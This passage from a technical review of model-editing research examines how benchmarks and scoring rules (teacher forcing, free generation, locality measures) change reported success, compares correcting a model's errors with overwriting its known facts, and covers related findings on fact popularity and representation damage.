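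Failing to answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact, given the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found. These failures are common on obscure facts too. For the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages in their data, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Sadi and colleagues found nearly the opposite in three other models. They took 111 facts that the models had got wrong in longer answers and asked about each one separately, in case the earlier text had caused the error. The models got only 2 right. A wrong answer to an obscure question can therefore come from missing knowledge in one model and failed recall in another, so the tester has to check the model being edited.

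Outdated facts need different treatment because the old answer was once correct. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish correcting an error, where the model should drop the old answer, from updating a fact, where the model should remember it as history. After they used MEMIT to change GPT-J's US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the model still named Barack Obama as the former president instead of Trump. The same problem appeared more generally in their test of single updates, where ROME gave the new answer to almost every question about the present, but at most 2.4% of its answers about the past were right. A set that mixes errors with outdated facts therefore needs separate rules for what should happen to the old answer.

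Yin and colleagues tested how current a model's knowledge is by arranging facts in dated chains, such as successive US presidents. They asked GPT-J about each entry and took the latest one it recalled as its current knowledge. This dates each fact separately, which is more informative than a single cutoff date for the training text. It can still mislead, since a model may correctly say who took office in 2021 but name the predecessor when asked who is president now. That error would come from failed recall rather than outdated knowledge. Yin and colleagues also added an invented future fact to every chain to keep the benchmark from expiring, so some of its updates are counterfactual edits.

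GRACE's third benchmark mixes corrections of mistakes with updates to labeling rules. It uses a BERT model trained to sort US Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 1982 by topic, then corrects it on 931 cases from 1991 to 2009. The official labeling rules had changed over time, and the researchers enlarged the change by relabeling First Amendment and due process cases in the training data as civil rights, and union cases as economic activity. The unedited model classified 55% of the later cases correctly. When it labels a First Amendment case "civil rights", it is following the rule it learned, so the edit is an update, whereas labeling a tax case as criminal is a mistake. The researchers know which labels they changed, so they could have scored the two groups separately, but the published accuracy combines them.

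## Applying the edits and scoring the answers

After listing the model's real mistakes, a tester still has to apply the edits and decide whether each new answer counts as right. The scoring rules can greatly change the result. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the same six methods, correcting the same model on the same questions, averaged 96.8% under one set of rules and 38.5% under another.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

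A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In free generation the model continues from its own tokens. In teacher forcing the tester supplies the right ones. Let x be the question, y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the edit target, and ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … the model's choices. At position j the model picks the most probable token v:

teacher forcing: ŷⱼ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

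free generation: ŷⱼ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁)

Suppose a tester edits a model to name Port of Spain as the capital of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit fails. Treating each word as one token, the two procedures might go like this:

| Position | Text so far, teacher forcing | Model's choice | Text so far, free generation | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (question only) | San (wrong) | (question only) | San |
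| 2 | Port | of (right) | San | Fernando |
| 3 | Port of | Spain (right) | San Fernando | (stops) |

The failed edit scores 2/3 under teacher forcing, but in free generation the model names a different city. The model got two of the three tokens right by completing a familiar phrase, which it could do without using the subject of the question.

This effect is large in practice. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) put 2,000 zsRE questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B and had another model judge the answers. On questions where Llama's answer disagreed with the dataset, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. Where it agreed, the figure was 40.6%, so the score barely separates facts the model knows from facts it doesn't.

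Teacher forcing can inflate a middling score, but not a perfect one. If the model picks the right token at every position, its own tokens match the supplied ones, so free generation from the same prompt starts with exactly the same answer.

Teacher forcing spread through shared code. ROME's released code used it for zsRE, and so did EasyEdit, a library that many later studies used to run and score their edits. *EasyEdit* (2023) defines reliability as the average accuracy on the edit, so readers can't tell from the definition whether a score came from teacher forcing or free generation. The library now offers both, and some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), treats free generation as a core measure.

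### QAEdit

*The Mirage of Model Editing* used edit requests meant to resemble ordinary question answering. It took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google; 11,313 from the trivia collection TriviaQA; and all 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult. GPT-4 marked the subject of each question, which methods such as ROME need, and reworded the question to test generalization. To test locality, the paper paired each item with a random question from zsRE, the kind that reveals little damage.

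QAEdit includes questions a model may already answer correctly, so the researchers first ask each unedited model every question, then edit it only on the ones it gets wrong. That left 12,715 questions for Llama 2 7B, 10,467 for Llama 3 8B and 10,213 for Mistral 7B, or between 53% and 66% of the set.

The three sources add up to 19,249 questions, the same size as QAEdit, so the researchers discarded none of them, though they should have discarded some. One example in the paper asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, and gives the target as Mary Kom, a boxer nominated in 2016. The dancer Rukmini Devi Arundale had been nominated in 1952. A model that named her would be marked wrong, and the edit would then teach it something false.

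### Four ways to flatter an edited model

The paper's own scoring framework is called WILD, for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding". It differs from the older scoring in four respects.

| Choice | Older scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question, identical to the edit request | The question with a short instruction to answer it |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
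| End of the answer | At the target's length | At a full stop, a line break or the model's end marker |
| Grading | Share of tokens that match | Right or wrong, as judged by GPT-4o-mini |

The fourth choice matters because a wrong answer can share tokens with the right one. In the paper's example about the song "If I Were a Boy", the target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and the output "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad" scores three out of five.

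To find out how much each choice contributes, the researchers ran controlled comparisons on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3 8B. Stacked in one order, their results show the success rate falling at every step:

| Scoring (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Add the instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
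| Then free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Then a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Then natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

The drop attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, the averages are 97.1 under the older scoring, 93.1 with free generation, 90.6 with a judge and 29.8 with natural stopping, so nearly all the loss comes in the last step. The paper's abstract names teacher forcing as the most severe problem, but it counts two leaks under that name, the target's tokens and the target's length. Hiding the tokens lowers the methods' average by 4 points without the instruction and 19 with it. Hiding the length lowers it by 61 and 20 points respectively, so the length seems to be the bigger leak.

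The text that the models write after the target explains why. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another gave April 1st as the answer to a question about April Fools' Day, then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The judge's instructions count both answers as incorrect. That is fair for the second, which misinforms the reader, but the only problem with the first is the repetition, which a simple rule would cut off. Reporting the two failures separately would have been useful. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that most edit targets have fewer than five tokens, while test templates often let the model write up to 512, which leaves plenty of room to spoil a correct answer.

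GRACE suffers most from the instruction, presumably because the extra words move the model's internal state outside the radius of the stored entry.

### Harder questions or stricter scoring

QAEdit differs from the older benchmarks in its questions and its scoring, so the researchers scored all three datasets both ways. They made single edits with six methods on three models, but left out MEND on Llama 3, where it doesn't run.

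| Average success (%) | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 95.6 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| WILD | 43.8 | 55.7 | 38.9 |

Changing the scoring on a fixed dataset lowers the score by 41 to 57 points. Changing the dataset lowers it by at most 1 point under the older scoring and by 5 to 17 points under WILD. The 17-point gap between CounterFact and QAEdit isn't only due to difficulty, since CounterFact has false targets and QAEdit has mostly true ones.

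The 38.5% in the abstract is the average WILD score of six editing methods, tested with Llama 2 7B on the QAEdit questions it had failed. FT-M scored 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. The abstract presents 96.8% as the previously reported figure, but it is also the six methods' average on the same questions under the older scoring, so the two averages differ only in how the answers were scored.

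### What known answers can't explain

The same distinction helps with the puzzle of why FT-M did so well on zsRE but fixed only about 60% of the verified errors in HalluEditBench. On zsRE, Huang, Chen and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B at 37.49% before editing and 99.98% after FT-M. The correction rate, meaning the smallest share of failures that FT-M can have fixed, is therefore

(99.98 − 37.49) / (100 − 37.49) = 62.49 / 62.51 ≈ 99.97%.

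Questions the model already knew therefore can't account for a drop to 60%.

Llama 2's starting score of 37.49% probably differs from the share of answers it already knew. When Pohl and colleagues tested an unedited GPT-J on zsRE, it scored 27.8% with token-by-token scoring and 6.6% when they searched its generated text for the answer. If Llama 2's score also counts tokens, the correction rate is a share of tokens, not answers. This hardly matters for FT-M, since any starting score up to 37.49% gives a correction rate above 99.9%. For FT-L, which ended at 53.82%, the same formula gives 26%, but the share of whole answers corrected could be quite different.

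Stricter scoring alone, on the other hand, can produce a drop of the right size. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, FT-M scored 100% under the older rules on every combination of three models and three datasets. Under WILD, it scored 61.1% on Llama 2's QAEdit errors and 56.2% on Mistral's, close to the 60% that HalluEditBench found for both. On zsRE with Llama 2, it fell from 100% to 56.2% on the same questions. Teacher forcing can't have inflated a score that would have been perfect without it, so FT-M's losses must come from the changed prompt and from whatever the edited model writes after the target.

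This doesn't prove that scoring explains the whole gap, because HalluEditBench doesn't use WILD's rules. Its own scoring rules are a little unclear. *The Mirage of Model Editing* lists it among the studies that inherited teacher forcing. That fits HalluEditBench's zsRE figures but is hard to reconcile with its main results, where the unedited models score zero, because teacher forcing would have given them credit for many tokens. Rescoring FT-M's HalluEditBench edits under the older rules could settle whether scoring explains the gap. A result near 100% would mean that it does, and one near 60% would point to the data.

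### A thousand edits in a row

All of the results above come from single edits. For sequential editing, the researchers took 1,000 QAEdit questions that all three unedited models had failed and applied the corrections one at a time. For Llama 2 7B the final model scored as follows:

| Method | Success, older scoring (%) | Success, WILD (%) | Locality, WILD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
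| WISE | 80.2 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 37.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Success under WILD averaged about 9% across the three models, or only about 3% excluding FT-M. FT-M is still not a good choice, because on Llama 2 it preserved half of its corrections but ruined nearly all of the unrelated answers. WISE would have looked usable under older scoring.

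Grouping the edits didn't make the methods work well. On Llama 3, MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M did best with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30%. When the researchers gave MEMIT 100 edits in five batches of 20, the first batch worked well initially but became less effective as later batches were applied.

These results depend on the editing schedule as well as the method. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to a growing collection and fine-tuning on all of it again, either after every edit or after each small batch. Both schedules retrain the model on earlier corrections, which FT-M never did here.

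### Measuring locality

Locality is supposed to compare the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, but many implementations compare them with reference answers instead. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 agreed with the reference on only 33% of zsRE's locality questions. On the other two thirds, the edited model gets credit only if it gives an answer that the unedited model didn't give.

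The mix-up also makes published numbers hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues define locality as an unchanged answer, so the unedited reasoning model should score 100%, but they list it at 15.5%. AlphaEdit's 13.5% after single edits is only 2 points lower, so it did little measurable harm.

Liu and colleagues propose to leave reference answers out entirely. They feed each locality question to both models and compare the probabilities for the first token of the answer. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. An easier one to interpret is the overlap between the k most probable tokens before the edit (A) and after it (B):

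overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

They tested the measures by making 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, which has a setting, λ, for how strongly to protect other facts. Turning λ down should make locality worse.

| λ | Tokens matching the reference, teacher forcing (%) | Same top token as before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 43.4 | 43.6 |
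| 1,500 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

Editing appears to have improved the model slightly by the older measure, and removing most of the protection makes almost no difference to that score, but the overlap falls steadily. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on matching tokens (45.3% to 43.3%) but lower on overlap (32.6% to 46.0%).

The overlap probably exaggerates the damage, though. After editing at the usual λ, the share of answers that matched the reference word for word rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, which suggests that the model had learned to give short, bare answers. If it used to begin an answer with "The" and now begins with a name, its first token has changed, but the answer may still mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that looking at one position misses much of what a model generates. A judge that compares the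 meaning of the two models' full answers would distinguish changes of style from changes of fact, and a tester could report its results alongside the overlap.

### Checks for a careful run

Free generation is the obvious place to start, and it matters even more for models that reason before answering. Ren and colleagues found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next token and then return to the outdated fact as it kept reasoning.

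It does need a careful grader. Pohl and colleagues looked for the target anywhere in the generated text, then checked 200 examples by hand. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model wrote about the Italian parliament and then claimed that he was born in Rome. This counted as a success because the target was Rome. Longer outputs produced more such false matches. Exact matching has the opposite fault, because it rejects synonyms.

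Whatever the rule, it has to be the same for every method. Pohl and colleagues applied three rules to the same CounterFact edits in GPT-J, made 16 at a time:

| Method | Tokens matched, teacher forcing (%) | Target more probable than old answer (%) | Target in generated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in the prompt | 39.1 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
| Four retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
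| MEMIT | 31.2 | 86.6 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 68.8 | 44.2 |
| No editing | 9.5 | 61.4 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four under the probability comparison, which is CounterFact's own rule, and last under token matching. The scoring rule should also be the one used to select the mistakes. Otherwise the unedited model may score above zero on questions counted as its mistakes.

The bottom row shows why an unedited control is worth the small effort. On RippleEdits, a test of related facts, the four edited versions of GPT-J scored between 47.5% and 53.7% on generated text, all below the unedited model's 54.3%. Without that comparison, the best edited score would look like a moderate success.

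A control also catches software faults. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes one that occurs when EasyEdit's sequential setting is off. The library restores the original weights before it returns the model, so a tester who then generates answers is scoring an unedited model. The result would match the control exactly, which should alert the tester. Singh also found that EasyEdit's built-in score counted 141 of 147 WISE edits (96%) as successful, while only 67% of the generated answers were right. WISE checks during generation whether to use its edited weights, and this check can fail even if the edit itself worked.

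Singh's own system had a related bug. A filter meant to stop stored edits from applying to the wrong questions was active in the code that computed probabilities but not in the code that generated text. Fixing it changed the results by 0.3 points or less, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Faults can also make a method look worse than it is. Suresh and Hariharan traced one low score to the prompt's format, not to a failed edit.

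If the edit target is the right answer to every test question, success rates also fail to penalize a method that produces the target too readily. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) pairs each success score with a "hallucination" score, which measures how often the target appears where it is wrong. With CounterFact edits, MEMIT scored 98.0% for success and 95.7% for hallucination. Singh found the same problem with tests of external-memory methods, which must decide whether a stored edit applies. In 1,689 benchmark queries, declining to use the edit was never the only right choice. After Singh deleted the relevant edit for about half of the queries, declining was the only right choice in 52 queries.

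A baseline that puts the fact in the prompt shows whether changing the weights was worthwhile. On single edits to the reasoning model, Ren and colleagues' retrieval baseline succeeded 85% of the time, against 43% for the best method that changes weights and 3% for the unedited model. But in Pohl and colleagues' zsRE test on GPT-J, putting all the facts in the prompt did only about as well as LoRA, scoring 65.6% on generated text against 65.3%. Singh's retrieval baseline did worse than ROME on CounterFact with GPT-J, partly because it disturbed unrelated answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* leaves out prompt-based methods, so its 38.5% figure doesn't apply to them.

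Finally, small tests need confidence intervals. Singh uses Wilson's, which for a success rate p on n edits runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The Wilson interval still has some width when a method scores 100%, as editing methods often do, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width. For 100 successes out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%. On Singh's 147 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit succeeded 131 times and ROME 123 times, giving overlapping intervals of 83% to 93% and 77% to 89%. Because both methods were tested on the same questions, counting the questions on which only one succeeded is more informative. The difference of 8 could mean that AlphaEdit alone succeeded on 8 questions and ROME alone on none, a split so lopsided that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. It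 could also come from a split of 20 to 12, which chance would produce about a fifth of the time. In sequential editing, even this comparison overstates the certainty, because one bad edit can spoil hundreds of later answers, so a tester would need to repeat the run with the edits in several different orders.

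## Comparing the correction of mistakes with the overwriting of right answers

QAEdit showed that changing the scoring rule can lower an editing method's success rate by more than 50 points. A high score on CounterFact in one paper and a low score on real errors in another therefore don't show that correcting mistakes is harder than overwriting right answers. Testing this requires making both kinds of edit on the same model and scoring them the same way, which few studies have done. One found corrections slightly harder and another found them slightly easier, but they compared corrections with different kinds of edit.

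### Corrections and likely substitutes

Hase and colleagues made their comparison in 2021, on zsRE. They shuffled its 151,631 questions, trained five copies of BART-base on 80% of them and kept 10% for testing. The models answered only 21% of the test questions correctly. They edited the models with SLAG, an improved version of KnowledgeEditor whose training covers several small weight changes in a row instead of one. Each edit's target was either the right answer or another answer from the model's beam search.

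| Edit target | Success | Generalization | Change in accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer from beam search | 97.4% | 97.0% | −0.30 points |
| The right answer | 94.5% | 94.5% | −0.24 points |

(Generalization here means that a reworded question gets the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is the target.)

The success rates differ by 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Corrections failed about twice as often as overwrites of right answers (5.5% compared with 2.6%). But the difficulty of corrections depends on the method. Plain gradient descent with well-chosen settings corrected 99.4% of the errors in single edits, so with that method corrections can be only slightly harder than overwrites.

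For methods that need training, the kind of edit they train on also matters. SLAG trained on right answers where the model was wrong, and on random answers from the dataset where the model was right. When Hase and colleagues trained it on beam-search targets instead, its success at correcting errors fell from 94.5% to 91.2%. MEND and KnowledgeEditor both trained on beam-search targets, so tests on real errors may have put them at a disadvantage compared with ROME, which doesn't train on example edits.

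This comparison provides little evidence about overwriting right answers. The models were wrong on 79% of the questions, so most of the beam-search edits replaced one wrong answer with another. The compared edits differed mainly in how likely the target already was under the model.

It also doesn't settle how corrections compare with CounterFact edits, whose targets are usually improbable. If edits are hard because their targets are improbable, CounterFact edits could well be harder than corrections.

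Other results in the paper suggest that mistakes should be fairly easy to change. When a model answered a zsRE question correctly, it gave the same answer to a rewording of the question 92% of the time, compared with 61% when it answered incorrectly. Editing the answers to other questions left about 96% of right answers unchanged but only about 75% of wrong ones. A correction thus tends to replace a weakly held answer with a target that may be improbable. A CounterFact edit also has an improbable target, but the answer it replaces is probably held more firmly if the model knows the fact.

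### How often a counterfactual edit overwrites a known fact

But models often don't know the facts in CounterFact. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 edits from CounterFact and 100 questions from zsRE. They edited the answer to each zsRE question twice, once to a false answer and once to the true one. They also checked what two of their models, GPT-J and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, knew before any editing.

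| Share of edits | CounterFact, false target | zsRE, false target | zsRE, true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J knew the statement to be replaced | 8% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 2 knew the statement to be replaced | 18% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-J already gave the target | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| Llama 2 already gave the target | 2% | 24% | 58% |

In the last column, the statement to be replaced is false, so "knew" means that the model had the wrong answer.

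Only 8% of the CounterFact edits on GPT-J and 18% of those on Llama 2 overwrote a right answer. With 100 edits per model, the 95% Wilson intervals are 4% to 15% and 12% to 27%. The other edits inserted a false answer where the model had no right answer before.

These shares depend heavily on how they are measured. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) gave unedited models the CounterFact prompts and checked whether their output contained the true answer. It did for 29.5% of the prompts with GPT-J and 31.8% with Llama 2. When the researchers added examples and an instruction to answer with a single entity, the figures rose to 47.9% and 57.0%. Rosati and colleagues found that Llama 2 got far more of zsRE right than of CounterFact, but with Ma and colleagues' plain prompts it did worse on zsRE, at 20.9%, than on CounterFact.

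So the 8% and 18% are probably too low, but even by the highest estimate, the edit in 43% of CounterFact's records is meant to overwrite an answer that Llama 2 doesn't give.

One reason is that the benchmarks cover obscure subjects. Ma and colleagues looked up how often people visit the entities' Wikipedia pages. In CounterFact and zsRE, pages with about 100 to 1,000 views a month are common. The question-answering sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA have more entities with 10,000 to 100,000 monthly views. A success rate on CounterFact therefore averages two tasks, overwriting known facts and inserting new ones, in proportions that vary with the model.

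### True and false targets under one scoring rule

Rosati and colleagues use zsRE twice, which comes close to directly testing whether it matters if a target is true. The last two columns below share the same questions, models, methods and scoring. Each cell gives the success rate for GPT-J, then for Llama 2 7B chat. IKE is a prompt-based method that states the new fact alongside worked examples.

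| Method | CounterFact, false target | zsRE, false target | zsRE, true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 1%, 31% | 22%, 47% | 35%, 51% |
| IKE | 92%, 22% | 98%, 62% | 98%, 65% |
| MEMIT | 78%, 98% | 92%, 94% | 95%, 92% |
| MEND | 91%, 49% | 100%, 86% | 100%, 94% |
| ROME | 84%, 97% | 92%, 97% | 95%, 98% |
| Average | 64% | 79% | 82% |

On average, true targets did 3 points better than false ones on zsRE, while false targets from zsRE and CounterFact differed by 15 points. For generalization, the differences were 5 and 32 points. Whether the target is true seems to matter much less than which benchmark the false target comes from. CounterFact's less likely targets may explain much of the gap between benchmarks, but its prompts are also unfinished statements rather than questions, so the format could contribute.

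The models already gave many of the true answers, so the small advantage of true targets isn't evidence that mistakes are easier to fix. Llama 2 gave 58% of them before editing but scored only 51% after constrained fine-tuning. Either the fine-tuning did more harm than good or the two figures count answers differently.

Rosati and colleagues split the edits by what the model knew before editing. They asked each edited model to write a short article about the subject, and a trained grader rated each article from 1 to 7 for how well it fitted the edit.

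- **Counterfactual updates**, which replace a right answer the model knew, scored slightly lower than edits that added a new fact.
- **Factual corrections**, which replace a wrong answer the model had, generally scored higher than edits that added a new fact.

These differences were too small to change the ranking of the methods. They were larger for short answers, where constrained fine-tuning did up to 40 points better in some comparisons.

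This fits the idea that models store wrong answers less firmly than right ones. It is less obvious why replacing a wrong answer should be easier than filling a gap. Perhaps a model with a definite wrong answer at least recognises the subject and the kind of answer the question needs.

The groups are very small, though, since 8% of 100 CounterFact edits is eight edits. The sorting also looks unreliable. GPT-J already gave the false answer in 5% of cases when that answer was the target but in 35% when it was the statement to be replaced, and these should presumably be the same answers.

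The finding is compatible with the 2021 result because the two studies compared corrections with different kinds of edits. Hase and colleagues found corrections harder than switching to a likely substitute, while Rosati and colleagues found them easier than adding a fact the model lacked.

### Why familiar facts behave differently

If some answers are more firmly fixed in a model than others, well-known facts should be harder to edit. Ma and colleagues tested this by sorting CounterFact records by the popularity of their subjects, then editing them with ROME and MEMIT. On the original prompts, success fell slightly as popularity rose. On reworded prompts, it fell much more steeply. ROME averaged 75% and MEMIT 78% on the reworded prompts with Llama 2 7B, but for subjects with many Wikipedia views, ROME scored about 14 points below its average and MEMIT 11. For subjects with many Wikidata links,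 the gaps were 21 and 13 points.

The old answer also seems to survive the edit. Ma and colleagues took 50 false edits that MEMIT had successfully made in Llama 2, then had GPT-4 play a user chatting about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model went back to its original answer. In another 22%, it rejected the new answer without settling on either answer. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a Stephen King novel, and the model contradicted this once the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist.

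A test that only overwrites right answers can't show whether corrected mistakes would return as often as right answers do. A misconception learned from many web pages might, but a mistake that began as a guess probably wouldn't, because the model would have little to revert to.

#### What the training text contributes

Popularity is only a stand-in for what is in the model's training data. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) examined the training data directly in *LMEnt*. They labeled the people, places and things in every passage of English Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown", and trained small models, with up to 1 billion weights, on the text. The labels let them count the passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer. This count tracked a model's ability to recall the fact more closely than page views did.

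They also tested how easily an edit makes a model give a false answer. For each fact that at least one saved version of the model had gotten right, they chose up to 50 false answers of the right type from entities that appear with the subject in the training text. A prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome and then ask for the capital. The edit succeeded if the model answered "Rome".

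Edits worked best when the original answer had rarely appeared with the subject (in 1 to 10 training steps) and worse when it had appeared often (in 100 or more). They also worked better on facts that the model had switched between getting right and wrong during training. Training history can therefore be used to measure how firmly an answer is fixed in a model without relying on the model's final probabilities, though this requires saved copies of the model from the training run.

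More surprisingly, the model accepted a false answer more readily if that answer had rarely appeared with the subject. This seems to conflict with the idea that likely targets are easy, but an entity can appear alongside a subject for many reasons. Marseille often appears with France because it is a French city, which may make it harder to present as the capital. A careful test would record both how strongly two entities are connected and how probable one is as the answer to a question about the other, since these are separate quantities.

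Gottesman and colleagues put their edits in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so their results don't directly explain why ROME or MEMIT fails on popular facts. Ma and colleagues did, however, find a similar pattern for those methods.

#### Rare facts with true targets

Familiarity appears to help when the target is true. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took medical facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted how many PubMed documents mention both a fact's subject and its object. They then used five editing methods to insert the facts.

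| Method | Success, fewer than 10 documents | Success, 1,000 or more | Generalization, fewer than 10 documents | Generalization, 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 98.7% | 68.4% | 72.5% |
| MEMIT | 86.2% | 89.9% | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| MEND | 91.3% | 91.0% | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| IKE | 83.9% | 85.9% | 43.7% | 48.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 34.8% | 40.4% | 44.6% |

A fact's rarity makes little difference to how often edits succeed on the edited question. But with every method, generalization is 3 to 5 points higher for the common facts, whereas in Ma and colleagues' test it was lower for popular subjects.

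Ma and colleagues inserted false answers, whereas Yi and colleagues inserted true ones. Familiarity could plausibly help an edit that agrees with the training text and hinder one that contradicts it. If so, the mistakes that seem easy to correct based on CounterFact results would be the hard ones.

The reversal is worth testing, but it isn't established, because there are other explanations. Among the rarest medical facts, 90.4% have several right answers, and the proportion falls as facts become more common. If an edited model answers a reworded question with a different, equally correct treatment, that would count as a failure. Before editing, rarity had almost no effect on accuracy for facts with only one right answer, which suggests that the number of right answers matters a lot. Yi and colleagues also kept the facts their models already knew, and models know more of the common ones.

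### Damage to other answers

A successful edit can still harm the rest of the model, so one task could do more harm than the other even if both were equally easy. The 2021 comparison found almost no difference. Accuracy on other questions fell by 0.30 points after switches to a likely answer and by 0.24 points after corrections. But accuracy doesn't reflect many of the changes, because the most easily disturbed answers are wrong ones, and they usually change to other wrong answers.

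Rosati and colleagues found more of a difference in longer text. Their grader rated how well each article agreed with other known facts, again from 1 to 7. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B chat on zsRE, averaged over the five methods:

| | Unedited model | After a false edit | After a true edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about the edited subject | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Article about a related subject | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

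False edits lowered both ratings, while true edits lowered only the first. Some of the loss from false edits isn't damage, because some other facts should change too. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an article that puts it in Italy is consistent with the edit, but the grader would mark it down.

#### Distance on a ring

A synthetic dataset avoids this kind of ambiguity. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) arranged 2,048 numbered entities in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Each fact gives the entity that lies a given number of steps (one to four) clockwise or anticlockwise from another on one of the rings. They trained a two-layer model on random walks along these connections, and it learned 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring.

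The answers lie on a ring, so the distance between any two can be measured. A false edit that moves an answer to the next entity has distance 1. The researchers compared false edits at distances 1 to 4 with corrections of facts the model had learned wrongly. They measured recall on a ring that the editing method had neither edited nor tried to protect. The table gives the average loss in recall in percentage points. PMET is a locate-then-edit method similar to MEMIT.

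| Method | Correction | False edit, distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

False edits at distance 1 did less damage than corrections with every method, but those at distance 2 or more did far more. Distance clearly matters more in this experiment than whether an edit is false, but an average over all the false edits would have suggested that falsehood causes the harm.

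The model's wrong answer could be anywhere on the ring, so a correction can have any distance. A few distant mistakes might explain some of the 21.8 points that ROME lost, but not all of them. If a correction did as much damage as a false edit of the same distance, ROME's average would imply that at least a fifth of the corrections had a distance of 2 or more, while MEMIT's would imply at most about an eighth. Both can't be true, because all the methods made the same corrections. Corrections must therefore differ from false edits in some way other than distance, perhaps because the model's representation of a badly learned fact is already distorted.

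The paper's explanation is geometric. Inside the trained model, the states that represent the entities form a ring like the one in the data, and moving one of them far from its place distorts the rest. To measure this, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between every pair of entities' internal states in a matrix, D₀ before the edit and D₁ after it, and computed

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if nothing has moved. It rose about twelvefold between distance 1 and distance 2, and among models that had received corrections it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Ren and colleagues propose a related account for large language models, in which a local weight change spreads along fragile directions in the space of internal states.

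Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B, whose internal states for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers one, two or three months too early. As the false answers got further from the right ones, scores on a general reasoning test fell gradually and the ring became more distorted. They made many edits because earlier studies had detected harm in large models most consistently after repeated batches. A two-layer model has far less room to absorb a change, so the size of the losses in the table probably doesn't carry over to larger models.

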